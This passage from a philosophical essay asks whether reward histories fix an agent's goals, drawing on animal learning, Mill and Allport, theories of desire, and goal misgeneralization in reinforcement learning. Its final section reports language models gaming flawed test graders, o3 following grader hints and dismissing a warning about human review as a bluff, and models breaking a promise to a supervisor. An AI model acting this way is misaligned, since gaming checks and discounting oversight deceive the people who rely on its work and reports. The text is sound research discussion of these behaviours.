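Food explains how both agents came to press. But the planner also presses because it predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, and a pellet is worth something to it now. It would stop if it had the information that either of these was no longer true. Premise 1 requires this of an action done for the sake of food.

None of this is true of the stored-value agent. If its reward had been water of equal value instead of food, it would have ended up with the same 0.67, as with the simple rule for response strength. So nothing in its present state makes food the target.

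Some researchers would still attribute a purpose to a model-free agent, which acts on stored values without planning. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain uses both stored values and planning, and describes the two methods as pursuing "identical rational ends". That is right in the sense that both estimate the chance that an action will eventually bring something valuable. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent can have intent, although intent in the everyday sense suggests planning and some grasp of causes. "System 1" is a common name for quick, automatic thinking.

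A man who drives to the office out of habit is still driving to work, which seems to support the view that an action can have a goal without being planned at the time. But if he remembers that it is Sunday, he turns round. He can override his habit because he knows where the road goes, whereas a pure stored-value agent lacks the knowledge to do this.

If "it presses for food" is a claim about what this particular press depends on, it is false of the stored-value agent. We can still say that the agent presses because pressing has been rewarded, and that it will press less as pressing stops being rewarded. This weaker claim applies to any kind of reward, and to a series of presses rather than a single one. It leaves open whether the agent wants reward itself.

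Philosophers also disagree about how much agency each method allows. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can also do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Comparing the two agents makes this view attractive. If an agent wants a pellet, the fact that pressing will bring one is a reason to press. This fact affects the planner as a reason should, because it no longer counts in favor of pressing once the pellet is worthless.

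Butterfill sets a higher standard by requiring awareness of a reason as a reason. A planner can multiply 0.67 by 1 and press without any view about whether pressing is reasonable, so by his standard it could act for a purpose without acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what one's actions would lead to as the essential property of agency, which would seem to exclude the stored-value agent. These disputes are partly about what to call an agent, and all sides could accept the figures in the table.

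### Which method is in charge

Although planning is much more flexible, animals sometimes rely on stored values because, as Kool (2018) explains, planning always takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value. Planning can also go wrong, since an animal that thinks several steps ahead may lose track or skip a branch.

Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their model, each method estimates the value of each action and how uncertain that value is. Early in training, planning gives the less uncertain estimates, because a single experience immediately affects its estimates for every step that leads to the food, while stored values update step by step. More training makes both less uncertain, but some uncertainty always remains because the world may change and old evidence goes out of date. Each step of search also adds some error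 to planning, which practice does not remove. Stored values eventually become less uncertain than planning for a lever press, which is two steps from the food, but planning remains less uncertain for going to the tray, which is one step away.

The simulations reproduced the main findings about rats. After long training, lever pressing became insensitive to the value of the food, but going to the tray remained sensitive to it. When the simulated rat could earn two different foods with two different actions, it had less experience of each action, and the planner kept control of both. Daw and colleagues were not trying to fit exact numbers, and they admitted that the evidence about the tray was less persuasive. Studies of brain damage support the idea that the two methods are separable. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation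 however long they train. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even briefly trained rats insensitive to it.

Daw and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why some rats keep pressing until they have tasted the devalued food again. They propose that the planner's estimate of the food's value is already correct but too uncertain for the planner to take control, so stored values produce the pressing. Tasting the food reduces that uncertainty. On the usual account, the rat is mistakenly pressing to get the food, whereas on theirs the same pressing isn't aimed at getting food. They predicted that rats whose stored-value system no longer works should stop pressing without having to taste the food again.

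Later evidence suggests that stored values and planning often control choices together. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, which reviewed the research up to 2013, describes a task in which people make two choices in a row. Suppose the left door usually leads to a blue room and the right door to a green one. This time the left door leads to the green room, and a choice there wins money. Someone who relies on stored values will tend to choose the left door again, because it paid. A planner will choose the right door, because it usually leads to the green room. A mixture of the two methods fitted people's choices best, though the proportions varied widely from person to person. When people had to do another demanding task at the same time, they relied mainly on stored values.

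This last result supports premise 3, since a distraction can change what a choice depends on without changing any past reward. Mixing planning with stored values also makes some claims about purpose a matter of degree. Suppose a rat's tendency to press is 60 per cent planning and 40 per cent stored value. When the food becomes worthless, the value of pressing falls from 0.67 to 0.27. We could reasonably say that the rat had been pressing largely for food, and there may be no more exact answer.

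The two methods may also affect each other. In the task with two choices, a brain region that normally follows model-free prediction errors also reflected the planner's predictions, especially in people who planned more. One proposed explanation is that planning trains the stored values. Programs can do this through rehearsal, in which the agent simulates a press, predicts the result, and updates the stored value as if it had really pressed. With our numbers, ten rehearsals after the illness would lower the stored value from 0.67 to 0.07, and the agent would hardly press the next morning. The stored value would then no longer summarize rewards the agent had actually received.

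### Selection inside the agent

A follower of Skinner might use these imagined presses to argue that the Law of Effect covers planning too. If reward can select among actions in the world, perhaps something like reward selects among actions in the head. Dennett, whose wallet example counted against Skinner, argued for something close to this in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (1975), reprinted in *Brainstorms*.

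Dennett began by arguing that psychologists have to explain how there come to be intelligent creatures that know what they want, which economists may simply assume. The explanation can't rely on a clever designer or a clever little man in the brain, because then we would have to explain that intelligence too. Darwin's theory explained the design of living things without assuming an intelligent designer, and the Law of Effect has the same form.

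Creatures that learn only by the Law of Effect must actually try everything, which is slow and sometimes fatal. Dennett therefore imagined creatures that also have an "inner environment", any part of the brain that can favour or reject a possible action before the body performs it. Many such inner selectors would be useless or harmful. But animals whose selectors happened to favour actions that work in the outside world would learn faster and more safely, so natural selection would spread those selectors. Experience could then improve the selectors.

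Dennett argued that genuine learning must involve selection. A system that learns acquires a new design. If a programmer supplies all of that design, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, nothing new has happened, and we have to explain the old design instead. Otherwise, something arbitrary, from inside or outside the system, must contribute to the new design. Arbitrary changes will improve a system more often than chance only if it can reject the bad ones, so it needs a way to generate candidates and a way to test them. Programmers call this generate-and-test, and Dennett took its wide use in artificial intelligence as support for his argument, which he called "as intuitive as it is sketchy".

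Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, doubts that all useful learning works by variation and selection. An animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad could still learn that one event predicts another. For example, two nerve cells might both connect to a third, with only one connection strong enough to make it fire. If the cell with the weaker connection is regularly active when the third cell fires, its connection can strengthen until that cell can make the third fire on its own. The animal has then learned a correlation without trying out any candidates. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a process counts as variation and selection only if something assesses consequences. Dennett could say that the brain has selected this connection from among many, but that would stretch the word "selected".

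A planner seems to need both kinds of process. It can learn that pressing a lever brings pellets the way a dog learns that a bell precedes food, whether or not it wants pellets then. As Godfrey-Smith points out, this knowledge alone does not make an animal press. An animal with nothing else would expect food when the lever went down, but would have to wait for that to happen. The planner also considers pressing, predicts the pellet, and compares that result with the alternatives, which is generate-and-test in Dennett's sense.

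But this does not show that past rewards determine what a press is for. The inner test depends on the consequences the planner predicts and how much it values them now. The planner can therefore reject a press that has been rewarded every time, as in the table, or choose an action it has never performed. A reinforcement history records the actions the agent took and what followed them, so it leaves out actions the agent only considered. A behaviourist could widen the history to include imagined actions and their predicted results, but the account would then explain the press by what the rat expects and now values, which is the explanation Skinner wanted to replace.

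Dennett wrote that even the simplest creatures with an inner selector would be "too intelligent for behaviorism to account for", and he warned against confusing explaining with explaining away. His argument concerns where planners come from. If it is sound, any creature that can choose a lever press by thinking ahead is the product of a long process of selection, and no designer had to foresee it. Two planners with the same ancestry and training could still differ in whether they press for a pellet, because only one of them has since found out that pellets now make it sick.

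History more plausibly explains the value of 1 that the planner gives a pellet when it is hungry. Evolution and past meals presumably set this value, which the planner did not get by predicting what pressing would do. Without some such source, the inner test would have no basis for judging outcomes.

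## Goals that outlast the rewards that produced them

A person can keep a goal long after the rewards that produced it have stopped. Their reinforcement history may then include the goal only as a step towards something they no longer want.

### Money wanted for itself

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people first want it only for what it buys. Yet many come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for the things it buys fade.

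Someone who wanted money only as a means should care less about it as he wants to buy less. An old man who wants to buy nothing, yet keeps moving his savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, seems to want the money itself. By premise 1, his behavior is evidence of a new goal.

Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. To reconcile the two claims, he said that money wanted for itself has become "part of happiness". G. E. Moore ridiculed this in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) by asking whether the coins themselves are part of a pleasant feeling. Mill could answer that having the money pleases the old man. But wanting to have money and wanting the pleasure of having it are different goals, and Mill's example does not show which one the man has.

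In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. Any remaining bond between a motive and its origin "is historical, not functional". One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves it now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a musician who mastered his instrument because someone had insulted his playing. Nobody would insult it now, but he loves the instrument more than anything else in the world. The pianist whose parents praised her for practising could be a third example.

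Allport's animal evidence is weaker than these stories. He cited rats that had learned a task while hungry and often still performed it when full. Other rats kept taking a long path to a goal for a time after they had learned a short one. He also described an experiment in which W. C. Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the ears had healed, but the rats were still cleaning them unusually often. All of this behavior could be habit in the later, experimental sense, and none of it shows that a rat wanted clean ears or liked the long path. The sailor is a better example because his craving could lead him to buy a boat, book a cruise or move to the coast.

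The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practice turns means into ends, he asked, why don't perfectly practised skills such as walking and dressing become powerful motives? Allport answered that a skill motivates us only while we are still mastering it. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, whereas an adult walks to get somewhere. Art and learning are never finished, so they can motivate someone for life. This fits a pianist still working on a slow movement, but it is less clear that it explains the banker's longing for the sea.

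### Whether the rewards have stopped

A behaviourist can explain these cases without supposing that motives become independent. Money has accompanied food, warmth and company so often that it has become a conditioned reinforcer, like the sound of the magazine. Skinner thought money was especially powerful because it had accompanied so many kinds of reward. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reports that experiments have given this idea modest support at best.

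Intermittent reward could explain why the behaviour lasts. One of Skinner's pigeons, which had rarely earned food, kept pecking for hours after the food stopped. Occasional rewards may also sustain the habits of a miser who enjoys a purchase once a year or a pianist who gets a compliment now and then. A motive may seem to no longer need reward when the behaviour is still sometimes rewarded, or when we have not waited long enough for it to fade.

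We can test whether an animal wants a conditioned reinforcer only as a means to food by making the food unappealing. Rigoli describes an experiment that Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. Rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar dissolved in water, and the experimenters then devalued the sugar by making the rats ill. The rats then got a lever that turned on the cue but delivered no sugar. If they valued the cue only because it led to sugar, they had no reason to press the lever. They pressed it anyway, and since the lever was new to them, they weren't pressing out of old habit.

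Rigoli concludes that the rats sought the cue for its own sake. That may go too far, because the cue could have strengthened pressing in the way Thorndike described even if the rats didn't want to see it. An experimenter could check by pairing the cue with a shock, away from the lever, and then counting presses with the cue switched off. If the rats immediately pressed less, they had probably been pressing to see the cue. The same test could show whether Skinner's rats had come to want the sound of the magazine.

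A clear result would not decide between Allport and the behaviourist, because conditioned reinforcement might be how new ends arise. The two disagree about what happens if the original rewards never return. Rigoli reports that a conditioned reinforcer gradually stops motivating an animal that keeps experiencing it without any innate reward. A behaviourist should therefore expect the miser to lose interest if money keeps coming in but never again brings him anything else he likes, while Allport should expect him to stay interested. The trial would have to last a long time, and a decline in one setting might not be conclusive, since responses that have died out in one place can reappear in another.

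The pianist's case is harder to test, because she enjoys playing. If her enjoyment counts as a reward, the rewards never stopped, and a behaviourist can explain why she still plays. But she may enjoy playing only because she now cares about it. In that case, the behaviourist and Allport agree on the main point, that her playing no longer depends on praise.

### Praised for honesty

Suppose parents praise their daughter whenever she tells the truth about something she has done wrong, and she becomes truthful. She may have come to want honesty, praise, the pleasure of being praised, or a reputation for honesty. Her history fits all four, because whenever she told the truth, her parents praised her, she enjoyed the praise, and they thought better of her.

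We can tell these goals apart by putting her in new situations. Say she finds a purse on an empty beach and could post it back anonymously. Another day, a stranger on a train asks who spilled the juice. She knows that he praises children who own up, and that he will never see her again or tell anyone she knows. Or he asks while she is taking a medicine that she knows stops her from enjoying praise. Assume that honesty has a small downside for her each time and that nothing else matters to her.

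| What she wants | Purse on the beach | Stranger on the train | Stranger, while on the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Returns it | Owns up | Owns up |
| Praise | Keeps it | Owns up | Owns up |
| Pleasure of being praised | Keeps it | Owns up | Keeps quiet |
| Reputation for honesty | Keeps it | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |

Even a fuller record of rewards might not show which goal an agent has. Suppose a girl's parents praised her for being honest, but also for telling her grandmother a polite lie. That makes it more likely that she wants praise, but she might still have come to love honesty and felt uneasy about the lie. The record shows what her parents rewarded, but she could have learned to value something else.

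Rigoli suggests that a goal could outlast the rewards that produced it if a person generalises from the behaviour that was rewarded. Someone who wins approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might adopt the single aim of respecting tradition and pursue it in new situations. Another person with the same history of rewards might adopt the aim of pleasing their parents. Rigoli calls the idea speculative, and nobody has tested it. Similarly, a program trained by reward can end up pursuing something its engineers did not intend.

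Present behaviour can be ambiguous too. In Rigoli's example, a laboratory volunteer follows an instruction to read words and ignore their colours. Doing this well may matter to her in itself, or she may want to feel capable, escape boredom, impress the experimenter or simply comply.

The girl may instead have had no definite goal before she found the purse. If she had never considered whether to be honest when nobody would know, she may decide on the beach, and her choice may affect what she wants from then on. In that case, her history would not have determined her goal, and the table would predict nothing because no row yet described her.

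### Whether pleasure is always the goal

According to the usual version of psychological hedonism, which Tilley (2018) calls intrinsic hedonism in *Butler's Stone*, the girl, like everyone else, desires only her own pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake. She desires other things as means to or sources of pleasure. Returning the purse does not refute this, because she may expect to feel good about having done the right thing, or to feel guilty if she keeps it.

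The best-known objection comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop. He argued that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we have an appetite for food and not for stones. Similarly, if the girl is pleased that the owner has the purse back, she must already have wanted the owner to have it. Butler concluded that we desire such things themselves, not just the pleasure they bring.

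Sober (1992) replied that Butler's premises are about what people want, whereas hedonism is about why they want it. Tilley explains that pleasure can depend on a desire even if the *expectation* of pleasure produced the desire. The girl might have wanted to return the purse because she had heard that returning lost things feels wonderful, and then enjoyed returning it because she had got what she wanted. Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, tried to block this reply by claiming that we cannot expect pleasure from something until we desire it. But we can expect pleasure from something we don't yet desire, for example when someone we trust recommends it.

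Tilley thinks Butler's argument still removes one reason to accept hedonism, although hedonism might still be true. People often notice that getting what they want is usually pleasant, and infer that they wanted the pleasure all along. But if Butler is right that some pleasures occur because we have satisfied a desire, that explains the pattern equally well, whatever the desire's source.

Appealing to reinforcement does not help the hedonist much either. Pleasure may have strengthened the girl's honesty without being her goal, just as food strengthened the stored-value agent's pressing without being its goal.

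Mill defended hedonism by claiming that desiring something and finding it pleasant are "two parts of the same phenomenon". This makes hedonism very hard to refute, but it also means the theory predicts little. If wanting the owner to get her purse back already counts as finding that prospect pleasant, we still have to find out whether the girl cares about the owner, praise or her own reputation. Mill admitted that a thoroughly virtuous person carries out her purposes without thinking of pleasure, even when they bring her more pain than pleasure, and he attributed this to habit. But someone who keeps finding new ways to help people is not acting from habit in the sense that psychologists test for.

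### Desire as a source of learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder connected desire to reward without making pleasure the goal. *Desire* (Schroeder 2006) distinguishes theories by whether they take the essential feature of a desire to be that it leads to action, involves pleasure, or opens us to reward-based learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the action theory as the most widely held. On that theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some. Warren Quinn's counterexample was a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. He has the disposition, but he does not seem to want the radios on.

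Schroeder defended the learning theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats their example of Juan, a beginner at dancing who takes a matching step back and sees his partner smile. If seeing the smile makes his brain release a learning signal, similar to a positive prediction error, that makes him more likely to step that way again, then on this theory Juan wants her to smile, or wants something the smile signifies, such as her approval. The desire is the lasting arrangement in his brain that lets the sight or thought of a smile set off the signal, so he has it even when he is asleep.

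According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Schroeder holds that we want something for its own sake only if representing it can go on producing the signal without a continuing association with anything else. In Mill's example, the old man wants money for itself if gaining it would still drive his learning after he had stopped connecting it with anything it could buy. The girl wants honesty for itself if the thought that she has told the truth is enough to drive her learning. Two girls with the same record of praise could differ in this, which supports premise 3.

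Because the desire for food comes and goes with hunger, Schroeder's theory treats food as something we want only as a means to keeping blood sugar and the like at the right level. The reviewer objects that a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely doesn't want it merely for that purpose. The reviewer also thinks Schroeder uses "reward" in two senses without distinguishing them. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person has earned or worked for, whereas in learning theory it is whatever causes reinforcement. Schroeder needs the two senses to be the same to conclude that learning theory reveals what desire is.

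Pober raises a different problem, using the example of Homer, who loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, he did not want the bar, because eating it produced no positive signal. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that he wanted the taste he remembered and was wrong about where to find it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that he wanted the bar, and proposes that to desire something is for the brain's reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. Homer's expectation comes before the purchase, so it can help explain why he buys the bar.

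The devaluation experiments partly support Pober's revision. A rat that fell ill after eating pellets, and still presses for them because it has not tasted one since, is in much the same position as Homer. Pober can say that the rat wants pellets, whereas Schroeder would have to identify something else that it wants. Haas defends a broader theory, on which desiring something can consist in attributing either reward or expected value to it, so her theory also covers things we want only as means, which Schroeder deliberately left out.

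### Reward as evidence

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a single number and tries to get more of it. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that nothing plays both roles in people and animals, contrary to two views that assume something does.

Nativists identify reward with innate signals that food, sex and injury set off. Such signals are simple enough for an animal to learn from. But if they are also what we ultimately want, then love and science are just ways of getting more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them directly. On the goal-based view, reward is the achievement of whatever we want for its own sake, such as our children's well-being. Haas describes a version from Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, in which the brain calculates reward from our distance from goals we have set ourselves,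 such as going to graduate school. De Font-Reaulx objects that we seem to learn such goals, and that learning them would require some earlier target. He adds that reflective goals work very differently from simple rewards like calories.

His own proposal is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to increase. He compares this to vision. Signals from the retina change our estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Other evidence can also change an estimate of value. Someone about to eat a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. An agent that understood its situation would not press the button, because doing so would only give it misleading evidence.

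De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that learning can fail if the signals mislead. Suppose basic value depends on healthy eating and a doughnut has a value of 0.2, but its sugar always produces a signal of 1. If the agent's estimate starts at 0 and closes a fifth of the gap to the signal each time, the first doughnut brings it to 0.2, which happens to be correct. The fifth brings it to 0.67, and further doughnuts push it towards 1. Learning from the signal gives the right estimates only if the signal is right on average. Otherwise, the agent needs another source of evidence, such as the label.

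It is also unclear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and points out that we can explain Kurt's behaviour even if holiness does not exist. But we call an optical illusion misleading because we can measure the object and find that it differs from how it looks. If nothing in the world makes estimates of value right or wrong, it is hard to see why the button's signal is misleading and a meal's is not. De Font-Reaulx treats this as a further question.

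His view also fits awkwardly with Mill's example. He holds that nothing has purely terminal or instrumental value for us, because every motive aims to track expected basic value. So the old man who loves money for itself and the young man who is saving for a house have the same ultimate aim and differ only in their estimates of that value. But if we told both men that money would never buy anything again, the young man would stop saving, and the old man might not.

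## Artificial agents trained by reward

Engineers can record every situation an artificial agent meets in training, every action it takes and every reward that follows. If the record of rewards fails to show what the agent is trying to do, a behaviourist can't easily say that the record is incomplete, as they can with a rat or a pianist. Engineers can also copy the trained agent exactly and test each copy in a different way, which nobody can do with a rat.

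### How reward changes a network

Most of these agents are neural networks. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as the picture on a game screen, into a probability for each action it could take. During training, the agent acts, a separate program calculates a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the weights. In the simplest of the widely used "policy-gradient" methods, the rule for each weight is

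change in weight = α × (reward − baseline) × g

Here g measures how much a small increase in the weight would have raised the log-probability of the action the agent just took. The baseline is roughly the expected reward, and α sets the step size. An action that brings more reward than expected becomes more likely in similar situations.

A simulated rat might have a single weight, w, and press a lever with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w starts at 0, the learning rate α is 1, the baseline is 0 and each press earns a reward of 1, five presses raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.83.

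The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, and the network need not receive it as an input. Engineers usually fix the weights when training ends, and they can then switch off the program that calculates rewards. The simulated rat will still press with probability 0.83. Adams's rats also got no food for pressing in his tests, but unlike the simulated rat, they could learn from its absence.

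### Whether training by reward makes an agent want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that a capable reinforcement learning agent need not want reward above everything else. Textbooks often suggest that it would, by describing such agents as trying to maximise their reward. Turner called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

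In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward. Turner saw no reason for it to seize the button, because training has not strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button. A robot that cares about tidying could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

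This assumes that training has made the robot care about rubbish. Turner thought it had because the robot was probably processing information about rubbish when the reward came. He allowed that someone who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be may become more interested in reward. So the effect of a reward depends partly on what is going on inside the learner, which the record of rewards leaves out. Turner originally wrote that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward, but later corrected this to say that they make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The corrected description is more accurate, but it leaves even more uncertainty about what the robot ends up caring about.

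Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this doesn't mean they will want reward, because training just as strongly favours agents that pursue anything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around, training also favours agents that head for red things. He added that evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but most people mainly want other things. This is a good argument against the claim that reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to want the place rather than red things, or either of them rather than reward.

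Mathematicians have also proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner objected that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He wrote that if the conditions did hold for people, our learning would force us to become drug addicts.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that had simulated needs, got reward for relieving them, and could relieve them directly instead of working. In both tasks, the agents took this shortcut and left the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more reward. When the shortcut carried a modest penalty, they solved the task again. These agents took reward without doing the task, as a reward optimizer would. But the shortcut was available while they were learning, so reward could strengthen it like any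 other action. Turner had anticipated this, and advised keeping a reward button away from an agent until it can model what pressing the button would do. One could test whether the agents were seeking relief by fixing their weights, letting them discover that the shortcut no longer relieved their needs, and seeing whether they stopped using it.

### Agents that do respond to reward

In 2023, Turner restricted his argument to policy-gradient methods that use no model of the world. Other systems calculate, as they act, how to get reward. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches through possible continuations for moves that lead to a win. Programs of this kind often give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because their reward depended on winning and not on the margin. Turner replied that AlphaZero judges positions by a learned estimate, so it may be aiming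 at something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning. Ordinary games can't show which it aims at, because winning and the reward for winning always occur together. A simpler system that drafts a hundred answers and sends the one a scoring program rates highest is a clearer case, because its choices change at once if the scoring program is replaced.

Policy-gradient training can also produce an agent that responds to reward as it acts. Suppose a simulated rat has two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to press left, and if we then fix its weights and switch the reward to the right lever, it keeps pressing left. But we could give another network a running record of its recent presses and rewards, and train it through many such switches. If we then fix its weights and switch the reward again, it will press the wrong lever a few times and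 then change to the right one. The same learning rule can produce both networks, so we can't infer from the rule alone whether the finished agent responds to reward.

Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed language models, which learn from large amounts of text before they are trained by reward. They already have the concept of reward when that training begins, so the training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He has since said that, partly for this reason, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he once did.

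### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is the best-known demonstration that a full training record can leave an agent's goal undetermined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else was worth any. In training, it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and became good at the game.

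Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skill but used it for something other than what had earned the reward. The training record was equally consistent with an agent that was trying to reach the coin, the wall or the end of the level, or just to move right.

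The test with the moved coin was evidence against the coin as the agents' goal, but it did not rule out the wall. The team therefore made the wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that they were simply moving right. But each agent had two parts, one that chose the moves and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest just before the wall, so the same history of reward had shaped the two parts differently.

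Such an agent is easy to misjudge from its score. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but this is weak evidence that it wanted coins. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent, since a character crossing the level often runs into it anyway. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

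Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues changed the training history by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of levels. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents pursue it anywhere. These richer histories are much better evidence of the goal, because they include situations in which moving right missed the coin and so rule out "move right" as the goal. But engineers have to think of an alternative goal before they can include situations that rule it out, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general result that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

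Another of Langosco and colleagues' games resembles Mill's example of money. Agents needed keys to open chests and got reward only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Some even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they already had.

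It is less certain that the agents had goals in the sense of premise 1. Langosco and colleagues call behaviour goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains it better than a fixed set of responses does. Finding a way through new levels looks goal-directed by this definition, but an agent that acts on stored values could do it too. Butlin's account of which learning systems have goals might include these agents, but it would not show whether their goal was the coin.

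### Predicting goals from training

Even if a reinforcement history is consistent with several goals, we might be able to predict which one an agent will acquire. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried this with agents that learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some of the agents then trained on another object. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, many of them new to the agents, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

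The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the results predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second.

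Their explanation borrows from psychologists' theories of conditioning. Each colour and shape has a value, an object's value is the sum of the two, and training raises both until the sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, every value starts at 0, and colour and shape share each increase equally. Training on a red cross gives red 0.5 and cross 0.5. If the agent then trains on a red plus sign, red already supplies 0.5, so the remaining 0.5 is split, raising red to 0.75 and plus to 0.25. This agent will favour a blue cross over a blue plus, although it trained on the plus more recently. If we reverse the order of training, it will favour the plus.

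The full model, which allows some features to be easier to learn than others, has 57 fitted parameters. It predicted the preferences of 298 agents from their training better than several alternatives did. This gives some support to the view that history explains goals, but Brown and Young fitted the parameters to the behaviour of similar agents outside training, so the predictions rest on facts about the learner as well as its rewards. Those facts vary between agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young usually found. Brown and Young used only one type of network, and ignoring the order of training made their predictions only slightly worse.

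### Language models and their graders

Companies train language models by reward on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader might run tests on the model's code. A model could learn to solve the user's problem, to pass tests, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will accept. These goals lead to different behavior when the tests have flaws. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four models before and after this kind of training. In all but one of the evaluations, the training made the models exploit flaws more often on average.

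Turner has since argued that such cheating does not by itself show that reward is the aim. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem might do so because it wants reward, because it wants the tests to pass, or because similar shortcuts worked in training and have become habitual. Even if the model writes that it is doing this to get more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. Turner pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

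OpenAI found that its o3 model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during training to improve its abilities. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model is told to give either an odd or an even number, while a hint indicates that a grader rewards the other kind. A late version from this training followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when warned that people would review its reasoning, and it tended to dismiss the warning as a bluff. The environment sets following instructions against earning reward, but the model may have taken the hint as a sign of what the tester really wanted.

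Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs beforehand. They trained copies of a model to predict the text of thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task no matter what and that the company's leadership insists on honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how a model behaves.

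Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often we should expect o3 to break its promise if a single consideration decided the matter, and how often it actually did.

| | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
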